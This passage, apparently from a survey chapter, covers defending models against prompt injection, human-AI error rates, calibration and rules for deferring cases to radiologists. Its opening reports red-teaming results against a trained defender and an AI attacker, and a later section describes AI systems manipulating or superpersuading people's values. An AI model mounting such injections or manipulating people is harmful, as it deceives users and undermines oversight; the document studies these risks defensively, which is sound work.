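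The trained model also had to learn when not to refuse. A model can score well by refusing every request that involves a password, because it will then never reveal one. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests written to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

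On OpenAI's fixed internal test of prompt injection, the defence's success rate rose from 44% to 100%. People who could adapt their attacks did better than the attacks in the fixed test. Guo and colleagues hired 127 testers, let them revise their messages as often as they liked, and usually offered a $510 bounty, split among those who succeeded against a given system on a given type of task.

| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the tester succeeded |
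|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

The output monitor was another copy of the trained model that read the whole conversation. If it judged that the answer had broken the ranking, the attack counted as a failure. Training clearly made a large difference. The monitor's further benefit is less certain, because with about 265 tasks per system, the 4.6-point difference could be off by about five points in either direction. The testers used the same types of task as the training, so these figures may not apply to very different tasks.

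The training had modest side effects. The model's everyday answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before the training. Its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed.

Guo and colleagues also froze the defending model and trained a version of GPT-5 that had no safeguards to attack it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it succeeded more often as training went on. Adding the output monitor slowed its progress, even though such safeguards had done little for the trained defender on fixed tests. The 11.7% figure therefore applies to people who made about 50 attempts per task, and an attacker with more time or computing power could expect to do better.

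## Estimating whether a person would catch the model's errors

Tests of how well a model handles distribution shift and attacks usually measure the model alone. But if a radiologist checks each answer before anyone acts on it, patients' safety also depends on how many of the model's errors the radiologist corrects and how many of its right answers the radiologist changes to wrong ones.

### The combined error rate

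Suppose the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The radiologist corrects a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overturns a share $u$ of its right answers. The combined error rate is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)u = u + e(1-c-u)$$

The first form adds the model's errors that get through to the right answers that the person makes wrong. The second form shows how the combined error changes when conditions change. If $c$ and $u$ stay the same, each extra point of model error adds $1-c-u$ points of combined error, which is the passed-on share.

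For example, if a radiologist errs on 20% of films when working alone, corrects half of the model's errors ($c=0.5$) and overturns 5% of its right answers ($u=0.05$), the passed-on share is 45%.

| Model alone | Unaided person | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 7.25% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% |
| 40% | 20% | 23% |

When the model has a 5% error rate, the radiologist makes its results worse. Out of 100 films, the model gets 5 wrong. On average, the radiologist corrects 2.5 of these but also changes 4.75 of the 95 right answers to wrong ones. When the model has a 40% error rate, the radiologist improves its results considerably but would do better without the model.

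The combined system beats the model alone only if $e$ is greater than $u/(c+u)$, about 9% here. It beats this radiologist working alone only if $e$ is below about 33%. Between those figures it beats both. The same radiologist, working in the same way, can therefore improve the results of a mediocre model but worsen those of an excellent one.

A low passed-on share does not guarantee a low error rate. A radiologist who ignored the model and was wrong 20% of the time, independently of the model's errors, would have $c=0.8$ and $u=0.2$. The passed-on share would be zero, and the combined error rate would be 20% however often the model was wrong. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would also have a passed-on share of zero, but would be wrong half the time.

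Measuring $c$ takes a lot of films, because only the model's errors count towards it. If the model gets 40 out of 400 films wrong and the radiologist corrects 20 of those, the true $c$ could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 errors, or about 4,000 films. A tester could use fewer films by choosing more that the model gets wrong, but a radiologist who notices that half of the model's answers are wrong will probably check them more carefully than usual.

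### Why the two rates change

Both $c$ and $u$ may be different at a new hospital. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 5% to 40%, as in the table, and $u$ stays at 0.05. If the new errors are obvious, the radiologist might correct 80% of them, and the combined error rate would be 11%. If the new scanner confuses the radiologist too, $c$ might fall to 0.3, and the combined error rate would be 31%. The passed-on share would be about 11% in the first case and 68% in the second, even though the model deteriorates by the same amount in both.

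The radiologist's trust in the model can change too. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model this with a simple rule. People keep their own answer on cases where they feel sure. On the other cases they follow the AI with probability

$$r = 1 - D$$

where $D$ is how often the AI contradicts them on the cases where they feel sure.

If the model contradicts a radiologist on 5% of those cases, $r$ is 0.95. If a shift raises that share to 40%, $r$ falls to 0.6. Suppose that on the uncertain films the radiologist would be right 60% of the time alone, whether or not the model is right. On those films $c$ is $0.6(1-r)$, so it rises from 3% to 24%, but $u$ is $0.4(1-r)$, so it also rises, from 2% to 16%. Because the radiologist ignores the model more often, they catch more of its errors but also lose more of its good advice.

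More worryingly, the rule implies that if the model gets worse only on films where the radiologist feels unsure, neither $D$ nor the radiologist's trust changes. The radiologist still misses 97% of the model's errors on those films. A network that missed only very small tumours, which people also find hard to see, could fail like this for a long time.

Amin and colleagues base the rule on behavioural studies, but it is still an assumption. Real people may react more slowly or to other signs of trouble, and the experiments with failing advice, described later, are a better guide. They also propose using two models, one trained to agree with people when they feel sure and one trained to be right when they don't. In an evaluation built from recorded human accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model. The danger is that the first model also agrees with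 people when they are confident but wrong.

### When people and models make the same mistakes

A person's own knowledge puts a ceiling on $c$. Unless the model's answer prompts some new thought, a radiologist can correct an error only on a film that they would have read correctly alone. Let $h$ be the unaided person's error rate and $w$ the share of cases that both get wrong. Then $c$ can be at most $1-w/e$, and

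$$w = eh + \rho\sqrt{e(1-e)\,h(1-h)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. With $e=10\%$ and $h=20\%$, unrelated errors coincide on 2% of films, so the radiologist could correct up to 80% of the model's errors. If $\rho=0.5$, they coincide on 8% of films and the radiologist could correct at most 20%.

Image labelling provides some of the clearest evidence that people and networks often make different mistakes. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes a way to merge a person's label with a network's probabilities. If the network gives category $y$ a probability $m_y$ and the person answers $k$, the merged probability of $y$ is proportional to

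$$m_y \times \Pr(\text{a person answers } k \mid \text{the truth is } y)$$

Suppose the network gives "dog" 50% and "bear" 40%, and the person says "bear". If people say "bear" for 90% of bears but only 5% of dogs, multiplying the network's probabilities by these rates gives scores of 0.36 for bear and 0.025 for dog, so the merged answer is "bear". If the network had given "dog" 99%, the merged answer would have been "dog".

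| Photographs | Network's error rate | Person's error rate | Merged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet, 16 categories | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

On both collections, the merged answers were better than the person's or the network's alone. People responded without seeing the network's answer, so they could not over-rely on it. A person who sees that answer first may well do worse.

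Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied when combining people with neural networks improves accuracy. They used photographs distorted with noise, which people and a variety of networks had sorted into the same 16 categories. A person and a network could do better together than two people or two networks, even if one of them was noticeably less accurate. The more closely their confidence in each answer was correlated, the smaller the difference in accuracy had to be for the mixed pair to do better.

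*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that adding a less accurate person to an image classifier raised its accuracy more than adding a more accurate second classifier did. This fits with the finding that networks trained on similar data are often vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person who used an AI's answers perfectly would never do worse with them than without. The benefit is smaller when the answers overlap with what the person already knows, and when the person is more expert, because an expert has less left to learn. But perfect use requires knowing how reliable the AI is. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time, and has good reason to think the model is right 95% of the time, might sensibly follow it whenever they disagree. If a new scanner has cut the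 model's accuracy to 60%, a radiologist who still does this will be wrong 40% of the time.

### A threshold that does not hold

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have proved that a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a certain threshold. They say this threshold is roughly the partners' accuracy when both are equally accurate, so partners who are each right 80% of the time need a correlation below 0.8.

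The mathematics does not support this. For two partners with accuracy $a$, the paper's formula for the threshold correlation reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$. At 80% accuracy that is 3.2, not 0.8, and no correlation can exceed 1. The paper notes that the formula is exact only near chance, but applies the result to partners at 75% and 80%. Another of its formulas, for the accuracy of the best possible team, gives 75% for two people who guess by tossing separate coins, although the coins carry no information about the answer.

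The claim that no rule can help above the threshold also fails in their own model. Each partner receives a noisy signal about whether the answer is yes or no. Let $d$ be the distance between the average signal for "yes" and the average signal for "no", measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let $r$ now stand for the correlation between the two partners' noise. Adding the signals together doubles the distance between the averages and multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{2(1+r)}$. The combined sensitivity is therefore

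$$\frac{2d}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}} = d\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

which is greater than $d$ whenever $r$ is less than 1. Two partners who are each 80% accurate reach about 88% together if their noise is unrelated, 83% if $r=0.5$, 81% if $r=0.8$ and 80.3% if $r=0.95$. The benefit dwindles as overlap increases, but there is no cut-off.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also report that combining a person with an image classifier gained 4.2 points on average for pairs below their threshold and a statistically insignificant 0.3 points for pairs above it. The averages would look much the same if the gain shrank gradually as the pair's errors overlapped more, so a hospital would do better to estimate the overlap than to compare it with a threshold. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* estimates it for people and language models by fitting the correlation and each partner's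 reliability to data.

### How much overlap there is with a language model

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured the overlap on a much wider range of questions. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%.

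The model was wrong on 31.1% of the questions. People were right on only about 29% of those, or 8.9% of all the questions. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have been right on about half of the questions it missed. So even someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the people could have used the people's answers to correct less than a third of the model's errors.

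No such referee was available. The best rule for choosing between the two by their confidence was right on 69.3% of the questions, but the study was far too small to tell whether this 0.4-point improvement was real. (The next section compares rules for making this choice.) The model was often about as confident when wrong as when right. On the questions where it was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance.

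The overlap varied with the task. In one set of conversations with a possibly deceptive AI, people noticed attempts at social engineering while the model detected technical threats, and people were slightly more accurate overall. On very hard academic questions, both usually failed. The participants were members of the public and the model was small, so specialists working with a stronger model could have quite different values of $c$. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but people may also be unable to correct the ones that remain.

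### The average result of combining people and AI

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covers 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a model performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

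*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies, people with AI help did better than people alone mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were. Anyone could have matched the AI by always accepting its advice, so it is unclear what the person contributed.

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. The formula also helps explain the difference, because when the AI makes few errors, the person has few to correct and many correct answers to spoil, so even a small $u$ can outweigh a large $c$.

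Combinations of a person and a model did worse on decisions than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better on tasks such as writing than on decisions. Reading an X-ray is a decision, so the results for decisions are more relevant here.

The same researchers' 2026 update found a larger shortfall, but the two averages come from different technologies and tasks, so the increase does not show that people have become worse at working with AI. Neither average can replace measuring $c$ and $u$ at the hospital in question. A shortfall could come from people accepting too many wrong answers or rejecting too many right ones, and these problems need opposite remedies.

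### Altered images that affect people

If an attacker makes the model wrong on every film, $e=1$ and the combined error rate is $1-c$. The radiologist in the first example, with $c=0.5$, would be wrong half the time with the model's advice and 20% of the time without it. We therefore need to know whether alterations that fool a model also sway people.

Images altered to fool neural networks can also fool people a little. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several networks at once, changing each colour value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit. People saw each photograph for less than a tenth of a second, followed by random patterns that interrupted their visual processing, and had to choose quickly between two categories, such as cat and dog.

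People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals or on photographs with the same alteration added upside down, so the cause was not just a loss of image quality. When a photograph showed neither category, the alteration still pushed people's choices towards the one that the attackers had picked. The effect was much smaller on people than on networks, and because people saw each photograph only briefly, it is hard to tell whether the effect would last if they had longer to look.

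Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither did. Participants picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance. The bias was modest, but it persisted even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

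Slightly preferring one picture of a vase over another is very different from mistaking a vase for a cat. With time to look, a person would still name nearly all such objects correctly, so these experiments suggest that $c$ falls only slightly under the usual attacks. They are less reassuring about X-rays, where the sign of disease may be faint and a radiologist may already be undecided, because a small influence matters most in those cases. The attackers in both studies also did not train their alterations on people's responses, which might make a stronger attack possible.

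### Whether human values also fail in unfamiliar conditions

When a person judges a film or a photograph, a tester can check their answer against the correct one. When a decision depends on what people want or think is right, the person seems to be the standard. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, argues that this standard may also fail in unfamiliar situations, because human values developed in a narrow range of circumstances. If learned systems tend to fail outside the conditions that shaped them, there is little reason to expect human judgement of right and wrong to be an exception.

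Dai gives the example of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures turn out to have evolved. Is it all right to switch the game off? Would it be all right if the player saved it first but never meant to resume it, or if identical creatures were living in other copies? Most people have no settled intuitions about this, and any they do have came from very different situations. Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

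AI could make such situations common. Even a system that was trying to help might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer entertainment that they couldn't resist. In searching for what someone most wants, it might in effect be searching for adversarial examples to that person's values. It might also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation would be worse. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily check whether someone has adopted the values they wanted to instil, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, also discusses the danger of AI "superpersuasion".

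The best reply is that people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange, and put off a decision until they have thought about it or talked it over. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments vastly different from the ones in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they were trained on. Quick moral reactions may well be unreliable in a strange new world, but that does not mean careful deliberation is unreliable too.

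Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubts that the check would withstand a determined and very capable persuader. Errors can also overlap within one person, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe, and either intuition or reasoning can feel so certain that the person ignores the other. Cults and conspiracy theories show that human persuaders can already get past both.

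The reply seems right about situations that are merely unfamiliar, as long as people have time to think and can reverse the decision. It is much weaker against manipulation, because thinking carefully helps little if the manipulator also supplies the arguments. Neither side has measured how often human values fail in this way, and Dai has asked for evidence on how serious the problem is. Measuring this would require a standard other than the person's immediate judgement, such as what the same person concludes after a long discussion with people who have no stake in the answer.

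## Deciding which cases the model hands to a person

The radiologist sees only the films that a deferral rule hands over, so the rule has to identify, before anyone knows the right answers, which films the radiologist would read better than the model.

### Handing over below a confidence threshold

A classifier usually gives a probability to every possible answer, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest rule is to hand a case to a person whenever the confidence is below a fixed threshold.

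A threshold is easiest to interpret if the model is calibrated, which means that its confidence matches its chance of being right. Out of 100 answers with 80% confidence, 80 should be right, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain. Formally, for every level $p$,

$$\Pr[\,f(x)=y \mid \text{confidence}=p\,]=p$$

Suppose a calibrated model reads 1,000 films. Its confidence is 99% on 600 of them, 95% on 200, 80% on 100 and 60% on 100, so we expect it to get 6, 10, 20 and 40 wrong in those groups, or 76 in all. Suppose also that the radiologist gets 20% of films wrong, whichever ones the model hands over.

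| Hand over if confidence is below | Films handed over | Model's errors on the films it keeps | Radiologist's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 0 | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| 70% | 100 | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| 90% | 200 | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| 97% | 400 | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| (always) | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Raising the threshold steadily lowers the model's error rate on the films it keeps, from 7.6% to 1%. Beyond a certain point, though, total errors rise, because the radiologist is taking over films that the model reads more accurately. A supplier who reports only the accuracy on kept films can therefore improve that figure just by having the model hand over more. In practice, films that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so handing them over helps less than it does in the table.

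Calibration alone is not enough. A model that assigned 92.4% confidence to each of these films would be perfectly calibrated, but the rule would then hand over either all of them or none.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were often far more confident than accurate. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making it more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores $z_k$ by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

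$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. Developers choose $T$ using labelled examples that they kept out of training. For a yes-or-no question, adjusting $T$ never changes which films the model is least confident about. It can change which films fall below a 90% confidence threshold, but a hospital that always hands over the fifth of its films with the lowest confidence would hand over the same ones.

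### When confidence stops matching accuracy

Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used for calibration come from the same distribution as later cases. Suppose instead that a new scanner leaves the model's confidence unchanged but cuts its accuracy to 80% on the films where its confidence is 99%, and to 70%, 60% and 50% on the other three groups. The model alone now gets 270 films wrong.

With the threshold at 90%, the rule hands over the same 200 films as before. The radiologist gets 40 of those wrong and the model gets 180 of the other 800 wrong, so the combined error rate is 22%, compared with 20% for the radiologist alone. The passed-on share is about 85%. The radiologist's accuracy hasn't changed, but most of the new errors are on films that the rule doesn't hand over.

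The usual measure of this mismatch, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.194. Real shifts can produce larger errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 0.55 for uncalibrated models trained on ImageNet's photographs and tested on sketches. A method designed for covariate shift often reduced them to below 0.15.

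Ordinary temperature scaling does not help much, because the developer chooses $T$ before the shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models for satellite images. For one model, the calibration error on images with heavy artificial cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Combining several models reduced the error, but much of it remained.

Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse on shifted data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image classifiers were underconfident on photographs like those they were trained on. Shifts tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so these models became better calibrated as the researchers corrupted the images more heavily. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, and at the two most severe levels of corruption it left one of the newer models, EVA, with calibration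 errors 0.018 and 0.034 higher than without scaling. Results on ImageNet also carried over poorly to four medical datasets, so a hospital would need to check calibration on its own images.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the cases a system keeps. For any two confidence levels $a<b$, the cases between $a$ and $b$ must be no more accurate on average than those above $b$. In the example, the condition still holds after the scanner changes, because more confident answers are still more often right. A rule can therefore meet the condition even when its threshold is far too low.

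Doku also found cases where the condition fails. In a test on film ratings, the system's confidence depended on how many past ratings it had. This worked when the main problem was a lack of data, as with new users. When the test ratings came from a later period, raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three points, and the method did no better than dropping cases at random. A long history of ratings is misleading if tastes have changed. Measuring disagreement between several models, or accounting for how recent the data were, reduced the three failures to one or two.

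### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network becomes confident, rather than unsure, about inputs far from anything it has seen. These networks are built from units that output $\max(0,t)$, like the neurons in the exclusive-or example.

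Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are linear. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. It can therefore cross only finitely many, and eventually it stays in one region for good. There, the score for answer $k$ is

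$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. If $k$ is the answer with the largest $v_k\cdot x$, the network's confidence in it is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+a_j-a_k\big)}$$

which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. With two answers, $a_1=a_2$ and $(v_k-v_j)\cdot x=1$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha=1$, 99.3% at $\alpha=5$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=10$. Temperature scaling only slows this down, and a threshold doesn't help because the confidence is above it. The proof needs a mild condition, that no two answers have the same $v$ in a region, and it covers almost every direction.

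The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the permitted range. But the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

They also trained networks to be unsure about noise. Much as in adversarial training, they searched around each noise image for the version that made the network most confident. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like CIFAR-10's but show other kinds of object, it stayed at 76%.

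Later methods provide guarantees for inputs far from the training data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) achieves provably low confidence on such inputs. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) treats the network's weights as uncertain. For yes-or-no questions, the score and the uncertainty about it then both grow in proportion to distance, so confidence levels off below 100%. That level may still be too high, and *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) corrects this. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) instead combines the classifier with a detector so that confidence provably falls with distance. These guarantees usually do not cover a film from a new scanner, because it is too close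 to the training films.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector can score how unfamiliar each input is and pass the most unfamiliar ones to a person. Researchers test these detectors by mixing familiar images with images from another collection. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division of the unfamiliar images into near cases, which show new categories but otherwise resemble the familiar images, and far cases, which differ much more in content or style.

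*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a recent detector based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The last column below shows how many unfamiliar images the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUC | Unfamiliar images let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 | 37% |
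| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.000 | 0% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, other objects (near) | 0.842 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18% |

Simpler methods sometimes miss many far cases. In *AOE* (2026), a detector based on a CIFAR-100 classifier's own confidence let through 55% of near images and 59% of far ones. Detectors that update themselves during use can do much better on far cases. *OODD* (2025) describes one that reached an AUC of 0.936 on far cases for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.824 for the next best method, though near cases still overlapped considerably with familiar ones.

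These figures look even worse when unfamiliar cases are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 films are near cases and the detector performs as in the third row of the table, it hands over about 50 ordinary films and 4 of the 10 unfamiliar ones.

A model can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. Zech and colleagues' network could tell almost perfectly which hospital a film came from, so an equally accurate detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged nearly every film from the other hospital. The pneumonia model still read many of those films correctly. A hospital that handed all of them to a person would avoid the model's new errors but would no longer be using the model.

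### Learning from both parties' errors

Confidence thresholds and detectors ignore the person who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, which trains the rule on both parties' results. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system hands over case $i$ and 0 if the model decides it, let $m_i$ be the person's answer, and let $\gamma$ be the cost of the person's time. Training minimises

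$$\sum_i\Big[(1-s_i)\,l(y_i,f(x_i))+s_i\big(l(y_i,m_i)+\gamma\big)\Big]$$

where $l$ is the loss from a wrong answer. If the person's loss were the same on every case, handing over would have a fixed price, and the rule would only need to consider how likely the model was to be wrong. But people also have strengths and weaknesses. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should then decide those cases in spite of its uncertainty.

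Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when every error counts equally and the person's time is free. It hands over a case when

$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k\Pr(y=k\mid x)$$

that is, when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If handing over costs as much as 0.05 errors, the person's chance must be at least five percentage points higher.

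The choice of which cases to hand over can greatly change the number of errors. In a small example, a model reads 100 films with faint signs and is right 70% of the time, while a radiologist is right 60% of the time. On another 100 films, with an unusual but distinctive pattern, the model is right 85% of the time and the radiologist 98%. The model alone makes 45 errors. If a confidence threshold hands over half the films, the radiologist gets the faint ones and the total rises to 55. A rule that takes the radiologist's record into account hands over the distinctive ones instead, and the total falls to 32.

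Since errors are hard to minimise directly, Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as an extra answer that the network can give. For each training case, the loss is

$$-\log q_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{hand over}}$$

where the $q$'s are the network's probabilities for all the answers, including the extra one. The first term rewards the right diagnosis. The second rewards handing over, but only if the person was right. Suppose that films of a certain kind show pneumonia 60% of the time and the radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. The loss is then lowest when the probabilities are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.8, or 33% for pneumonia, 22% for no pneumonia and 44% for handing over. The network hands the film over, as the best rule would.

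Training the model and the rule together has another advantage if the model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases for which no single straight line can classify both well. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and may fit neither. If the person is perfect on the larger group, joint training can fit the model to the smaller one and hand the larger one to the person.

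*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the loss to several experts and to a choice of what extra information to obtain for them. An expert who would do worse than the others unaided can then be the best choice, if the information helps that expert enough to justify obtaining it.

### A rule with its own training distribution

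A learned deferral rule has to predict both the model's errors and the person's, and it can fail on unfamiliar cases like any other learned model. A new scanner may change which images the model misreads, which ones the radiologist misreads, or both, while the rule keeps sending the radiologist the kinds of images that needed human review before the change.

Suitable training data is also hard to get. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard method needs a person's answer for every training case. In fraud detection, people might review only the hardest 5% of purchases, so everyday records of their answers are incomplete and unrepresentative. This also makes it hard to update the rule for handing over cases later. A model that has specialised in the cases it keeps may also be useless on the others, which is a problem if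 reviewers are unavailable.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned rules with five thresholds on different measures of uncertainty. It used about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A good rule should make the model more accurate on the photographs it keeps. On familiar images, both learned rules did this when they handed over few photographs, but got worse as they handed over more. One had learned a shortcut and mostly handed over photographs with glaucoma, whether or not the model could read them correctly. When noise was added to the images, that rule tended to hand over photographs the model would have got right.

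Several of the uncertainty thresholds did better. The most promising, SWAG, compares answers from versions of the network with slightly different weights. But with another well-known method, which randomly switches off parts of the network, accuracy fell as the threshold handed over more images, even familiar ones. On photographs from a new type of camera, no model was accurate enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral rules.

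This is good evidence that learned rules can be fragile, but it doesn't show whether they are worse than thresholds in a combined system. The training used a fixed penalty for each case handed over and did not include doctors' answers, so the rules could not learn where doctors do well. Wundram and Baumgartner also tested only two learned rules on one main dataset.

### Rules that adjust during use

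The rule for handing over cases can try to adapt when the conditions or the people change. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) designed a rule for people whose accuracy varies over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly identified 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their rule uses how far the person is into the session and whether their last checked answer was right.

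In a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day, the rule achieved an average AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.792 for a rule that ignored time of day. The researchers had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart. In a separate test with photographs, most of the gain came from what the rule had learned in advance about how each person's accuracy usually changed over a session. Removing all feedback during use reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern.

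This rule tracks changes in the person and assumes that the task stays the same, so it does not address a new scanner. If it stops handing over cases because the radiologist is tired, there is also no new evidence to show when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check for recovery.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of experimentation into a rule that learns entirely during use. The incoming cases, the available experts and their accuracy can all change, and the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. Under certain assumptions, its average loss per case exceeds that of the best fixed rule of the same simple type by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$ over $T$ cases. Cutting this excess to a tenth could therefore take 1,000 times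 as many cases, and the best fixed rule may itself be poor if conditions keep changing. The system experiments by sometimes choosing at random among all its options, and although a hospital could accept random handovers, it could not accept the random diagnoses this also produces.

Another approach has the person and the model share each decision. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues have the person name a set of plausible answers, which the model then edits. When the person's set includes the right answer, the model should remove it in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, and when the set lacks the right answer, the model should add it in at least a share $1-\delta$ of cases. Each possible answer gets a score of 1 minus the model's probability for it. The model keeps an answer from the person's set if its score is at most $b$, and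 adds a new one if its score is at most $a$.

Both thresholds can adjust after each case. If the person's set contained the right answer, whose score was $s$, the update is

$$b\;\leftarrow\;b+\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[s>b]-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\eta=0.02$, wrongly removing the right answer raises $b$ by 0.019, and keeping it lowers $b$ by 0.001. The two balance when the model wrongly removes the right answer once in 20 cases. The update for $a$ works the same way with $\delta$, using the cases where the person missed the right answer.

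No assumption about the order or distribution of cases is necessary for this to work in the long run. After $N$ cases in which the person's set contained the right answer, the error rate differs from $\varepsilon$ by at most

$$\frac{1+\eta\max(\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)}{\eta N}$$

With the same settings, that is about five percentage points after 1,000 cases and half a point after 10,000.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on recorded human answers to photographs distorted with noise. In one test the amount of noise changed, and in another the people's sets grew from two answers to three. With thresholds fixed in advance under different conditions, the results drifted from their targets and did not recover, while with updated thresholds they stayed close throughout.

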